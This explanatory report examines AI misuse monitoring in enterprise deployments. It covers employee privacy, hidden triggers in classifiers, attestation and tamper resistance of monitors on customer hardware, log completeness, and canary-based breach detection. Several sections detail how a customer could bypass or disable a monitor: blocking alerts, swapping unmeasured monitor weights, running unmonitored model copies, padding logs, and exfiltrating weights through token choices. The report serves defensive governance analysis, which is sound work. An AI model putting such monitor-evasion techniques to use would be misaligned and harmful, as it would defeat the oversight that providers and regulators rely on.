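The bank's employees are in a much worse position because they type the prompts but didn't negotiate the contract and don't receive the alerts. Willing reports that under Anthropic's system the customer decides who reviews flagged activity. This keeps Anthropic's staff from seeing that activity, but an employee's manager could be allowed to review it.

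Stored prompts could show a manager who works late, who needs help with basic tasks, and who has drafted a complaint about the manager. Employers have repurposed less revealing systems. Kornweitz gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds, which an employer can also use to track attendance or check whether people are wearing face masks.

Even honest reviewers will see some private material. If the bank had 5,000 staff, each with 1,000 sessions a year, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would lead reviewers to open about 5,000 innocent conversations annually. Some would involve health problems or pay disputes. If a reviewer checking a cyber alert found evidence of expenses fraud, most people would want the reviewer to report it. But someone could then cite that exception as a precedent for searching all the logs for fraud, much as the Swedish government cited its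 old terrorism law.

The design of these systems would let an employer use AI safety alerts to monitor its staff, though documented cases are lacking. The risk isn't entirely new, since the bank could always have kept and read its own logs, but the new systems make it keep them and give it a respectable reason to read them.

European data protection law gives staff some protection by requiring organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. Kornweitz notes that it isn't always clear which purposes are incompatible. The bank could settle much of this itself by letting reviewers open only flagged conversations, keeping managers and the personnel department out, and showing staff representatives the log of who opened which conversations.

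### Promises, contracts and competitors

One reply from providers and their customers is that the provider can **publish its categories** of misuse, so that a new target becomes a visible change that people can contest. But a category such as "cyber misuse" can stretch from planning a break-in to reading about one. To prevent this, a provider would also publish examples, the number of alerts in each category and any change in the threshold. Koops's remedy, as Kornweitz describes it, is to assess a system regularly and make people justify any change, which requires knowing about the change.

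A **contract** can go further and forbid the provider to use records for anything else. The bank could sue if Anthropic broke such a promise. But the promise wouldn't protect the bank against a court order, as OpenAI's customers discovered, and the bank would have to renegotiate it when the contract came up for renewal. The bank's staff usually aren't parties to the contract.

Customers can also change supplier, and Anthropic's quick revision of its retention rule is good evidence that the threat of leaving works. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. That timing gave large customers' complaints unusual weight.

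Smaller customers got less. PYMNTS reports that the June retention policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use the most capable models. The threat to leave also wouldn't help against a rule that every provider adopted or the law required, and it doesn't help an employee who dislikes how the bank uses its logs.

Customer custody of the records is the most concrete protection, because a provider can't find new uses for records it doesn't have. But custody does little to prevent new targets, since the provider still writes the rules and its software still reads the text. Even if a bank held every key, the provider could change what the monitor looks for.

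### Proving what is on a list

Cryptography might replace some of these promises with proof. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed methods for checking an image scanner like Apple's without revealing its list. Scheffler and colleagues offer three kinds of verification:

- **Approval:** Outside groups, such as child-protection organisations, can certify that they approve the list.
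- **Absence:** The operator can prove that a particular lawful image is not on it.
- **Notification:** Users eventually learn if the system wrongly matched one of their images.

A proof of absence would help someone who worried that the list contained a well-known photo of the Tiananmen protests. Approval would be less effective against the secret face-recognition models, because the one extra image could pass as a genuine abuse image. Notification might expose the models, since the target would eventually learn that the system had flagged some holiday photos. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone can't fully settle whether to trust either the list or the software that uses it.

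These proofs work because a list has entries, and an image's fingerprint is either among them or not. A learned classifier instead consists of millions or billions of numbers that together turn a piece of text into a score. The provider could publish a cryptographic summary of those numbers to show whether every customer had the same classifier, and could perhaps also prove that the classifier gives one particular prompt a low score. But the bank's staff would want to know that it never flags people for organising a trade union, and there are endless ways to write about that.

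Testing can give part of the answer. If an auditor tries 3,000 randomly chosen prompts about trade unions and the classifier flags none, the auditor can be 95% confident that it flags fewer than about one in 1,000 such prompts. When no prompts are flagged, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Such a result would be good evidence that the classifier doesn't simply flag the whole subject.

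A clean result on 3,000 random test prompts would be poor evidence against a hidden trigger. Suppose the classifier reacts only to one organiser's name, which appears in one in a million such prompts. The chance that the test includes the name is about 0.3%. The auditor has the same problem as with the secret face-recognition models, and could find the trigger only by guessing the name.

Misuse monitors look for patterns across a week of conversations, so an auditor would need to test combinations of prompts as well as single ones. Providers also have to update the monitors as attackers change their methods, which could make last month's audit irrelevant. If the monitor is a language model with written instructions, the provider could at least publish the instructions. But attackers would read them too, and customers would still need proof that the provider was running the published version.

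### When customers narrow the monitoring

Monitoring may shrink when the customer holds the records and pays for the reviewers, although the argument from phone scanning assumes that it grows. Anthropic's customers set their own retention policies, The Stack reported, so a bank that had read about OpenAI's logs might keep records for less time to reduce its exposure to lawsuits. It might also move some teams to models that don't require monitoring, or tell reviewers to ignore alerts triggered by its security testers, who cause so many false ones.

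Each decision could be sensible, but the effects multiply. Suppose the bank makes four independent changes, and each leaves 80% of real attacks detectable. Only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, would still lead to an investigation. This fits Koops's definition well, because a series of small steps would have turned a working monitor into one that misses most attacks, without anyone at the bank having decided to ignore them.

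Anthropic has let eligible customers return to zero retention until its new system is ready. If that system works, customers will have gained a lot of privacy with little loss of safety. But the exception could become routine if customers keep asking for extensions.

An outsider would find this shrinkage hard to notice, because fewer alerts could also mean that the bank's staff were behaving better, that the classifier had improved, or that the bank had moved its riskiest work elsewhere. Providers can set minimum terms, such as how long customers must keep records and how quickly they must review severe alerts. Customers would press to weaken those terms too, and they have already persuaded Anthropic to change its rules once.

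A bank could narrow and widen its monitoring at the same time. Its managers might find the logs useful for measuring productivity while its overworked security team stopped reading the cyber alerts. The bank would then watch its staff more closely but be less likely to catch the person asking about break-ins.

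## Tamper resistance: whether a monitor can be trusted on hardware the customer owns

If a misuse monitor runs on the bank's own machines, the bank can weaken it without asking anyone. A provider or regulator that relied on the monitor would want some assurance that it still worked. People often call such a device "tamper-proof", which can mean several different things:

- **Tamper resistance** is the degree to which a mechanism keeps working when the person holding it tries to alter or disable it. A good safe is tamper-resistant because a burglar needs hours and noisy tools to open it.
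- **Tamper evidence** means that interference leaves a trace that others can find, even if it succeeds. The button on a jam jar's lid pops up once someone has opened the jar, though it stops nobody from opening it.
- **Proof to a third party** lets someone who wasn't there check what happened. A signed delivery receipt can convince a court that a parcel arrived.

A device can resist tampering without revealing when it has happened. A safe is hard to break into, but a thief who opens it with a copied key leaves no trace. Other devices reveal tampering only to someone who can see them, like a jar lid with a button that pops up when the jar is opened. An AI provider in another country needs to be able to check remotely that the monitor has not been tampered with.

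### Why ordinary software can't bind the machine's owner

If Anthropic delivered Claude and a monitor to the bank as ordinary programs, the bank's administrators could stop the monitor, show it harmless text while sending the real prompts to Claude, or delete its alerts. Anthropic could add another program to guard the monitor, but the administrators could change that one too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to running AI models on hardware that keeps data secret, gives this as a reason to build protections into the hardware.

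Encrypting the monitor wouldn't solve the problem, because the computer has to decrypt a program to run it, and the owner of an ordinary computer can read its memory. Signing the alerts has the same weakness, because the bank can copy a signing key stored on its own machine and sign whatever it likes.

Software does better at making tampering evident, as long as someone outside helps. The usual method is a hash chain. Its fingerprints, unlike those used to match photos, change if anyone alters the data at all, and each new one combines the previous fingerprint with the latest record:

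hₙ = hash(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

If an outsider keeps Friday's fingerprint, the bank can't later remove Wednesday's conversation without causing a mismatch. The outsider doesn't need to see any conversations. But if nobody outside the bank has a fingerprint, the bank can delete the record and recalculate the whole chain. A hash chain also can't show that a record was true when the bank's software wrote it.

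### Why payment terminals work anyway

Shops all over the world use card terminals, even though the shopkeeper has physical control of the terminal and could profit from altering it. The terminal typically keeps its secret keys in a casing that erases them if someone opens it. A skilled attacker could probably defeat this, but the card company can limit the attacker's gain by blocking that terminal, reversing payments and looking for unusual patterns. If breaking into a terminal costs $100,000 and yields $10,000 before the company blocks it, few people will try.

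Confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a program is working on it, has a similarly modest aim. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote an industry body's definition, under which an attack should not be "economically or logically viable".

The same casing might therefore be good enough for one AI monitor but not for another. An employee hiding a minor breach of policy won't pay for a laboratory to defeat it, but a state-backed spying group might. A leading model's weights are worth far more than the money that passes through a payment terminal, and nobody can revoke a copy once it has been stolen.

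### How a chip vouches for software

The hardware behind most current designs is a trusted execution environment (TEE), which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, defines as a processor feature that protects a computation from the rest of the system. A program inside this sealed area, often called an enclave, can work on secret data that even the computer's operating system can't read. Remote attestation lets a distant party check which program is in there. It works like this:

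1. **Measurement.** As the system starts, the hardware takes a hash of each layer of software and combines it with the result so far: new value = hash(old value, hash of the next layer). If anyone changes a layer, the final value changes, and later layers can't undo this.
2. **Signature.** The checker sends a random number that it uses only once. The chip signs a statement containing this number, the measurement and a new public key for the enclave. The random number prevents the machine's owner from sending an old statement again.
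3. **Check.** The checker confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip, using certificates that lead back to the manufacturer. It then compares the measurement with a published reference value for the approved software.
4. **Key release.** If everything matches, a key service encrypts the secret key with the enclave's new public key and sends it. Only the enclave can open it.

The reference value is useful only if people know what software it stands for. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone can build an identical program from the published source code and compare the results. If one party builds the program alone, the others can't rule out that the party added something.

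Attestation also slows a model fairly little. The survey gives a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. The main cryptographic alternative, a zero-knowledge proof, doesn't require trust in a chip but makes a model several orders of magnitude slower, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), which was written during a fellowship with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

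Someone still has to trust the chipmaker. Gloria Z points out that anyone who has a chip's secret key, or can certify a new key, could produce valid statements about software that never ran. Some of the low-level code is also closed, so outsiders can identify its version but can't inspect it. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan would help, and some commercial products already use them, but outsiders would still see little of what happens in the factory.

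Attestation can support claims about safeguards as well as privacy. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) examines its use to prove that an AI agent ran with a particular safety check. Such a proof doesn't show how well the check works, so a monitor that misses half of all attacks would still pass. The paper also cites work that uses enclaves to certify a model's scores on safety tests, and a provider could do the same for a monitor's detection rate. An outsider would then know which monitor was running and how it had performed on a known set of attacks.

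### Sealing the model and the monitor together

The strongest design for a closed model on the bank's premises prevents the model from running without the monitor. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, has published a reference architecture for such models that includes most of the necessary parts. The provider ships the weights encrypted, and a key service releases the key only after attestation confirms that the machine is running approved software. If that software includes a monitor, the bank can't remove it and still get the key, because removing it would change the measurement that attestation checks.

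When someone at the bank asks Wednesday's question about remote access, the text enters the enclave, where the model answers it and the monitor checks it. The enclave then encrypts the record with the bank's key and writes it to the bank's storage. If the monitor detects misuse, it sends the bank an alert and could send the provider a signed label.

NVIDIA designed its architecture to protect secrets and doesn't include a misuse monitor in it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lets the customer decide what to log and keep, and lists operational logs among the things the model provider should not get. The parties can agree on logging rules, so a provider could insist on a monitor, but a customer may have chosen this design because the provider sees nothing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also want the program in the enclave to use the customer's data only as strictly needed to answer requests, so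 a monitor would need an exception.

Several details would decide whether the monitor could be relied on.

**The measurement has to cover everything that affects the monitor's behavior.** If it covers the program that loads the monitor but not the monitor's weights, the bank could substitute a monitor that never flags anything, and attestation would still succeed. The bank could also turn the monitor off undetected if the setting for doing so was in an unmeasured file. Gloria Z reports that an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized gaps of this kind, and thinks they may be the most likely way for such systems to fail.

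**The bank needs to inspect the software, but the provider wants to keep its detection methods secret.** They could split the monitor in two. The bank could inspect the code that decides where text may go, while the monitor's weights would arrive encrypted, like the model's. If the code let the monitor send the provider only one of ten categories and one of four severities, each label would have 40 possible values, or just over 5 bits of information. A monitor with a hidden target could still flag a trade union organiser, but it couldn't send out the conversation. The bank could also require a copy of every label.

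**The bank can block the monitor's alerts.** NVIDIA accepts that whoever runs the machines can switch them off or block the network, so the bank could let the monitor run but stop its alerts from getting out. A provider could make the enclave stop answering after a set number of sessions without an acknowledgement from outside. A bank with 5 million sessions a year has about 14,000 a day, so a limit of 50,000 would let it keep working through a network failure of three or four days. The bank couldn't secretly reset the count by restarting the machine, because the enclave would have to ask for the key again.

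Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers can run a retired version of the enclave with a known security flaw and use it to get at the model's weights. The key service therefore has to reject old versions promptly, so the bank must install updates or lose access to the model.

Even if all of this worked, the monitor would cover only the sealed model. The bank could run a different model on another machine, and that model's traffic would never reach the monitor.

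### Who is protected from whom

Most confidential computing protects a user from the company that runs the computer. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, handles AI requests from Apple's devices on Apple's servers, and is designed to show that Apple can't read them. The AI company Cohere's *Security Model* describes a similar service for businesses, which keeps prompts secret from both Cohere and the cloud company that hosts the machines. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for ordinary confidential-computing hardware, also addresses spying by the provider and the cloud host.

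| Design | Who has the machine | What it protects, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Users' requests from Apple |
| Cohere's encrypted service | Cloud company | Prompts and responses from Cohere and the cloud company |
| NVIDIA's design for closed models on premises | Customer | Weights from the customer; prompts from the provider |
| The same design with a misuse monitor | Customer | Weights and monitor from the customer; prompts from the provider |

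Tamper resistance depends heavily on who has physical possession of the machine. At Apple or a cloud company, a dishonest technician has to get past locked cages, cameras and colleagues. If the bank's managers are behind the misuse, they control the bank's cages and cameras and can give an attacker as much time alone with the machine as the attack requires.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University found in 2025 that physical access can defeat the protections behind current attestation (Georgia Tech, *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*; Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). Intel considers such attacks out of scope. AMD took the same position in an October 2025 security notice and said it plans no fix. NVIDIA also says in its guidance for closed models on customers' premises that the design doesn't protect against physical attack. Cohere lists attacks that need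 deep physical access as a remaining risk.

The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a guarded cloud data centre, but much less satisfactory when a monitor runs on hardware held by the company it monitors. Today's attestation alone can't assure an outsider that a determined company with physical access hasn't tampered with the monitor.

The technology is still useful against other wrongdoers. A thief who has broken into the bank's network over the internet can't open the server, and a dishonest administrator who works remotely usually can't either. NVIDIA's design is meant to stop people with powerful software access from reading protected memory, though it doesn't cover side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing. For an honest bank dealing with a stolen key or a rogue employee, a sealed monitor would be a clear improvement on an ordinary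 one.

A successful attack on a monitor also has more limited consequences than one that releases the weights. As an invented example, suppose 200 customers have the same model on their premises, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of a successful physical attack. The chance of at least one successful attack each year is then about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). An attack that disables one site's monitor leaves the monitors at the other 199 in place, but if it releases the weights, anyone who gets a copy can run the model without a monitor.

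### What customers can already buy

On 2 December 2026, Amazon's cloud arm began offering Claude through AWS AI Factories, the first commercial service that let customers run it in their own data centres. The customer supplies space, power and cooling, while AWS installs and operates the machines (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude on-premises*). Customers already include the Turkish bank Akbank, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*. OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

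Amazon says Nitro v7, a new version of its security hardware, keeps both AWS and Anthropic from seeing customers' data. According to Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, Amazon also says Nitro v7 is one reason Anthropic agreed to the arrangement. Anthropic had a commercial reason too, because many companies were choosing open models they could run themselves.

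Anthropic's decision is some evidence that it trusts the protection, since its own weights are at stake. But AWS staff also maintain the machines, and they would probably notice if someone had taken a rack apart. For a complicit customer, the staff may be a bigger obstacle than the cryptography.

Сизов doesn't mention a misuse monitor. Amazon runs the safeguards when customers use Claude through Bedrock in the cloud, so it could sensibly put the same software in an AI Factory. But if AWS and Anthropic really can't see prompts or outputs, only the customer could investigate an alert.

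Attestation could prove to Anthropic that AWS was running the approved software, but Anthropic would still have to trust AWS, which designs the security hardware, operates the machines and sells the service. The security firm NCC Group reviewed AWS's claims about an earlier Nitro system in 2023, and a similar review of Nitro v7 would make it easier for outsiders to rely on AWS's claims about the newer system.

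Google's air-gapped version of Gemini runs on hardware that Google supplies, according to *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026). A new gateway for Google's on-premises service can log every request it passes to a model. These logs would help a bank's auditors reconstruct what staff had asked. An outsider would still need the bank to hand over the logs, and would have to trust that nobody had changed them.

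Another option is a standard that isn't tied to one cloud company. In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released one, the Weight Custody Manifest. It lets a developer set the conditions for decrypting its model's weights on someone else's hardware and withdraw access later. OPAQUE's platform chief says it "protects the model from the customer". A developer could presumably make an approved monitor one of the conditions.

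Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public test suite's 91 checks use synthetic evidence and test only the logic. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. Microsoft and Google hosted the AMD and Intel servers and had no reason to attack them. Pogorelec also notes that a valid signature looks the same whether the key is authorised or an attacker has extracted it from the hardware.

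### The problem with an isolated site

Attestation needs a checker that the machine's owner doesn't control. In the cloud this could be the provider's key service, but an air-gapped system can't contact it, so the key service has to be on the isolated network with the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the protection fails if someone other than the model's owner holds the key service and only software rules restrict its use. The provider could put the service in an enclave too, but then someone with physical access could attack both enclaves.

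An isolated key service also goes out of date. If researchers find a flaw in a chip's software, a connected service can stop accepting that version the same day, but an isolated one will keep accepting it until someone brings it an update.

The provider could give the site a key that expires after, say, 90 days, and renew it only after an inspection. The enclave would need a clock that the customer couldn't turn back, or a fixed allowance of requests. This would give the provider regular chances to notice neglect or refuse further service. But a military customer would probably object to a model that might stop working if an inspector couldn't reach the site. The appeals court had a similar worry about Claude in the Pentagon case.

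### Sealed enclosures for AI chips

Better enclosures might protect against physical tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing an AI chip in a casing with a smaller "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes between them. If someone tried to open the casing, the device would erase its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements. It could also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

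Such a device could prove which rules a particular chip had followed. Its guarantee processor probably couldn't judge by itself whether a week of questions looked like a break-in, because that takes a capable language model. But it might be able to check that an approved monitor had processed each request. Outsiders would still have to trust whoever made the casing and whoever wrote the rules.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares ways of building the enclosure. One derives the secret key from the physical properties of the casing, so that opening it changes those properties and destroys the key. A cheaper option is a tamper-evident enclosure, which only shows that someone has opened it. This suits chips that inspectors can visit and misuse that doesn't have to be stopped immediately. The paper warns that some old seals, including ones from the Cold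 War, can apparently be defeated, and suggests combining several kinds of protection.

These designs aren't ready to protect the bank's model next month. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that many anti-tamper techniques exist but that nobody has tested them extensively on the powerful chips used for AI training. One difficulty is that AI chips give off far more heat than ordinary computer chips, and a casing has to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in.

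A device that destroys itself when it detects tampering also has to avoid false alarms. If a bank had 10,000 chips and one in 1,000 wrongly detected tampering each year, it would lose ten expensive chips annually, so it might prefer a seal that breaks but leaves the chip intact. With inspections every 90 days, an inspector would find a broken seal about 45 days after the event on average. That might well deter a company that expects to still be operating at the next inspection, but it would be too late to help the victim of a break-in that took an afternoon.

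## Completeness: whether anyone can show that all use was monitored

Attestation, a chip's signed statement about the software it is running, can show a distant provider that an approved monitor on a customer's machine processed a particular prompt. To rely on the monitor, the provider also has to know that no prompt bypassed it, a property called completeness. Even perfectly tamper-proof hardware doesn't guarantee completeness, because the prompts that matter may never have reached that hardware.

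Phala runs AI models for other businesses and sells attested privacy as its main feature. In autumn 2026, an attacker broke into a Phala server that was running in a developer bypass mode, according to Miller (2026) in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that the attacker could read requests to one model for up to 18 days while the server processed them. An attestation from one of Phala's protected servers would have been accurate, but it would not have helped a customer whose prompts went to this one. NEAR AI, a competitor, had a break-in during the same weeks. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder reached 18 AI agents on an older system outside the company's protected environment.

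Customers who want privacy can partly solve this problem themselves by setting their software to send prompts only to servers that provide an attestation. Misuse monitoring can't rely on this, because the person sending the prompt may want to avoid the monitor.

### When the provider serves the model

The gap is small when the provider runs the model, even if the customer holds the records. Every prompt has to reach the provider's servers to get an answer, so the provider can at least count the prompts before it hands the records over. If Anthropic answered 14,000 of the bank's requests on Tuesday and the bank's storage has 13,997 records for that day, three records are missing.

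If the bank replaces an awkward conversation with a harmless one, the count stays the same. A hash chain reveals the swap because each new fingerprint depends on all the records before it. As a small example, suppose each record is a three-digit number, and each fingerprint is the remainder when 31 times the previous fingerprint, plus the record, is divided by 997. The table applies this rule to the bank's three questions about the break-in.

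| Record | Full log | Log without Wednesday's question |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: 214 | 31 × 0 + 214 = 214, remainder **214** | 31 × 0 + 214 = 214, remainder **214** |
| Wednesday: 583 | 31 × 214 + 583 = 7,217, remainder **238** | (deleted) |
| Friday: 907 | 31 × 238 + 907 = 8,285, remainder **309** | 31 × 214 + 907 = 7,541, remainder **562** |

The provider keeps only the final fingerprint, 309. When its monitor next reads the bank's storage and calculates 562, the mismatch shows that someone has changed the log. This toy rule is easy to cheat, since changing Wednesday's record to 100 and Friday's to 925 also gives 309. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, finding such a replacement is practically impossible.

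The check would require little storage. A SHA-256 fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so a provider that started a new chain each day and kept 30 days of fingerprints would store less than a kilobyte per customer. Separate daily chains would also let the bank delete old records on schedule without affecting the check on newer ones. Someone could try to guess a short prompt and see whether its fingerprint matched. Adding a random number to each record before hashing it, and storing that number only with the record, prevents this.

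Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's announcement describes such a check. Anthropic's retention page mentions cryptographic hashes, but in connection with prompt caching, which saves work when a customer sends the same text repeatedly. Given their expertise, both companies have probably thought of something so simple, but until they describe a check, an outsider shouldn't assume that a customer's log is complete.

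Even an intact chain covers only the traffic that the provider put into it. Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets an organisation retrieve data about its own use, doesn't capture sessions in apps on users' own machines, such as Claude Code, if zero data retention applies. Anthropic documents this, but a compliance officer who hadn't read the documentation could easily mistake the output for a full record. A chain at Anthropic would also omit questions that the bank's staff put to another company's model, or to Claude from a personal account.

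### When the customer runs the model

If the bank runs the model itself, it also creates the records. A manager who wants to hide something can have the bank's software never write the record, and the hash chain will still be intact because nothing was deleted. The bank could also disconnect the monitor for an hour at night or, if it has a usable copy of the weights, start a second copy of the model on another machine.

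One remedy is for the bank to send every request through a single gateway program, which numbers and logs it, and to set its network so that nothing else can reach the model. The bank's managers could still bypass the gateway, since they control the network. A sealed design like the one in the previous section is stronger, because the enclave holding the model can number the requests itself. If the provider gets signed counts from the enclave and request 4,812 is missing from the log, the bank would have to explain the gap. But the numbering would not reveal use of another copy of the model or of a different model.

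#### Accounting for computing time

Tax inspectors who suspect a pizzeria of hiding sales can compare the flour it bought with the pizzas it declared. Similarly, someone checking for unmonitored AI use can compare how long the chips ran with how long the logged work should have taken.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bank has eight chips that can each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or about 691 million tokens a day in total. If the log accounts for 400 million tokens but the chips were busy long enough to produce 600 million, someone should investigate the difference. This comparison would probably expose a bank that was secretly training another model or renting its machines to criminals.

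The accounts wouldn't expose the week's three questions because they will never balance exactly. The time needed for each token varies with the length of the conversation and the number of requests a chip handles together. If the accounts are accurate to within 2% of capacity, about 14 million tokens a day could go unexplained, enough for nearly 2,800 conversations of 5,000 tokens each.

The readings also have to come from a meter that the bank can't alter. Researchers have proposed sealing a "guarantee processor" in with each chip, which could serve as this meter, but it isn't ready for use. Even if the readings are accurate, the bank could fill the gap with fake records, for example by inventing a few thousand long, routine conversations about spreadsheets and claiming that the model had produced them.

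#### Recomputing a sample of the answers

A checker can catch fake records by rerunning some of the logged prompts through the declared model on a trusted machine and comparing the answers with the logged ones. But models pick each token partly at random, so the checker needs the same random numbers as the original run. Even then, the answers can differ because tiny rounding errors depend on how many requests the chip was processing at once.

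*MarginGate* (2026) reports that in two of Meta's Llama models, changing only the number of requests processed together altered between 0.32% and 0.59% of tokens, depending on the model and the test. Once one token changes, the rest of the answer may change too. If each token had a 0.4% chance of changing, only about 2% of 1,000-token answers would match to the end (0.996¹⁰⁰⁰), and a checker who required exact matches would accuse nearly every honest operator.

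*DiFR* (2025) offers two ways round this:

- **Token-DiFR** uses the same random numbers as the original run and measures whether the differences are larger than rounding errors would explain. It reliably detects a wrongly configured model from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the operator doesn't have to modify its standard software. At that size, it gives a verdict on the whole batch and can't say which conversation was wrong.
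- **Activation-DiFR** compares numbers from inside the model as it works. It can detect subtle changes, such as storing the weights less precisely to save memory, from as little as one token. It doesn't need the same random numbers, but the operator has to supply data from inside the model.

These results are impressive for checking whether an answer came from the declared model. Combined with accurate meters, they would make it harder to pad the log, because the bank would have to run the real model to produce each fake record, which would use more computing time. But recomputing can test only the answers the bank has recorded.

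Similar methods can detect theft of a model's weights. A thief inside a data centre could smuggle the weights out by hiding pieces of them in the model's apparently random choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a server, isolated from the main system, that reruns the model and estimates how likely each token was. In a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, this check limited a thief to less than 0.5% of the outgoing information, with the false-alarm rate set at one in 10,000. For a one-terabyte model on a system with heavy traffic, that limit would lengthen the theft from about a day to more than 200 days. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the same problem with statistics that let a checker examine the evidence continuously without causing more false alarms.

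A 200-fold slowdown seriously hinders someone stealing a terabyte, but it does little to prevent misuse, because a useful answer about breaking into a company might be two pages long.

#### Proofs and inspections

A cryptographic proof of inference would remove the need to rerun the model. The operator proves that a particular answer came from a model with a particular fingerprint. With a zero-knowledge proof, it can do this without revealing the prompt or the weights. But generating a proof is still far slower than generating the answer. If proving an answer took 10,000 times as much computing as producing it, proving one answer in 10,000 would double the bank's computing bill.

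More efficient proofs would be useful, but they wouldn't show that all use was monitored. The bank would prove things about the answers on its list, and the checker would still have to find out whether any were missing.

An inspector visiting the bank could look for anything missing from the list by counting the machines, tracing the cables, searching for extra copies of the weights and comparing the meters with the log. Such visits would make it risky to keep hidden servers on site. They would be less useful against a copy of the weights on a portable drive, or on a server that the bank rents in another country under another name. If the bank knew the date of the visit, it could remove the evidence beforehand.

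A gateway, accurate meters, recomputation and surprise inspections would together make it quite difficult to hide large-scale use of a model at a known site. Small-scale use could still be hidden, and a serious crime may require only a few conversations.

### What a random sample can find

Human reviewers, recomputation and proofs are all too expensive to apply to every conversation, so checkers will want to sample. A sample of the monitor's own records can't reveal missing ones, so to find omissions checkers need a separate list, such as the gateway's log or the provider's counts. They then pick entries from that list at random and check whether the monitor has a record of each.

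If a fraction *p* of the entries never reached the monitor, a sample of *n* will include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this probability for a sample of 300 entries and the sample size needed for a 95% chance.

| Share of use that bypassed the monitor | Chance that 300 checks find any of it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
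| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | About 300,000 |

An audit of 300 checks will therefore probably detect careless gaps in monitoring, such as a faulty gateway that drops one request in 100 or a whole department that has forgotten to switch the monitor on. It is very poor at detecting someone who bypasses the monitor only when it matters.

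In the earlier example, 10 of 10 million sessions involved misuse. If the culprits hid exactly those 10 from the monitor, a sample of 300 sessions would have about a 0.03% chance of including one. An auditor would need to examine about 2.6 million sessions, roughly a quarter of the total, for a 95% chance. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that "300 out of 300 records were present", but this would be almost no evidence about whether someone had hidden a cyberattack or a few conversations about a biological weapon.

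Comparing two lists of fingerprints takes little computation, so when a reliable separate list exists, the checker should compare every entry rather than a sample. A provider that serves the model has such a list. When the customer runs the model, the separate list usually belongs to the customer too, and anyone able to bypass the monitor may also be able to bypass the gateway's log. If someone bypasses both, the arithmetic overstates what the check would catch, because it holds only if every omission is on the separate list.

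The bank should also have to hand over a fingerprint of its records before the outsider announces which 300 entries to check. Otherwise it could wait for the announcement and repair only those entries.

### Planting inputs to see who reacts

Test inputs can be planted among ordinary ones to check monitoring, much as mystery shoppers pose as customers to check a shop's service. They can show whether the customer's monitor catches misuse and whether anyone responds. They can also reveal whether anyone at the provider reads prompts that should have stayed private.

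To test the bank, Anthropic and the bank's audit department could agree to send the three questions about a break-in from an ordinary employee's account over a week. They would see whether an alert appeared and how long someone took to call the employee. This tests the detector, the delivery of the alert and the attention of the security team together. If 50 such tests all led to an investigation, the auditors could be 95% confident that the bank would miss fewer than about 6% of similar cases.

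A dishonest bank can pass this test. The auditors can plant inputs only on routes they know about, so a secret copy of the model would never receive one. Managers who knew which account the auditors were using could also make sure the team responded promptly to alerts from that account. The tests should therefore come from many accounts, and few people should know about them.

#### Two million baited prompts

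In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports that the security company Dragos put bait in two million AI prompts that year and found three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored zero-retention settings.

The bait was unique web links and working passwords or keys, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Each secret appeared in exactly one request, so if anyone used it, the team knew which request had leaked and which route it had taken (McDaniel 2026, *Dragos Canary Study*). The team traced about 2,000 routes between customers and models. Many requests passed through several companies, because routers such as OpenRouter give customers a single connection to many providers and forward each request to one of them.

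The tests ran from July to November. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the earliest breach dated back to mid-July and that none of the three providers knew it had been breached until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and they tried some of the stolen keys within hours. Cornelißen adds that the stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the attackers had access at the point where requests enter its system.

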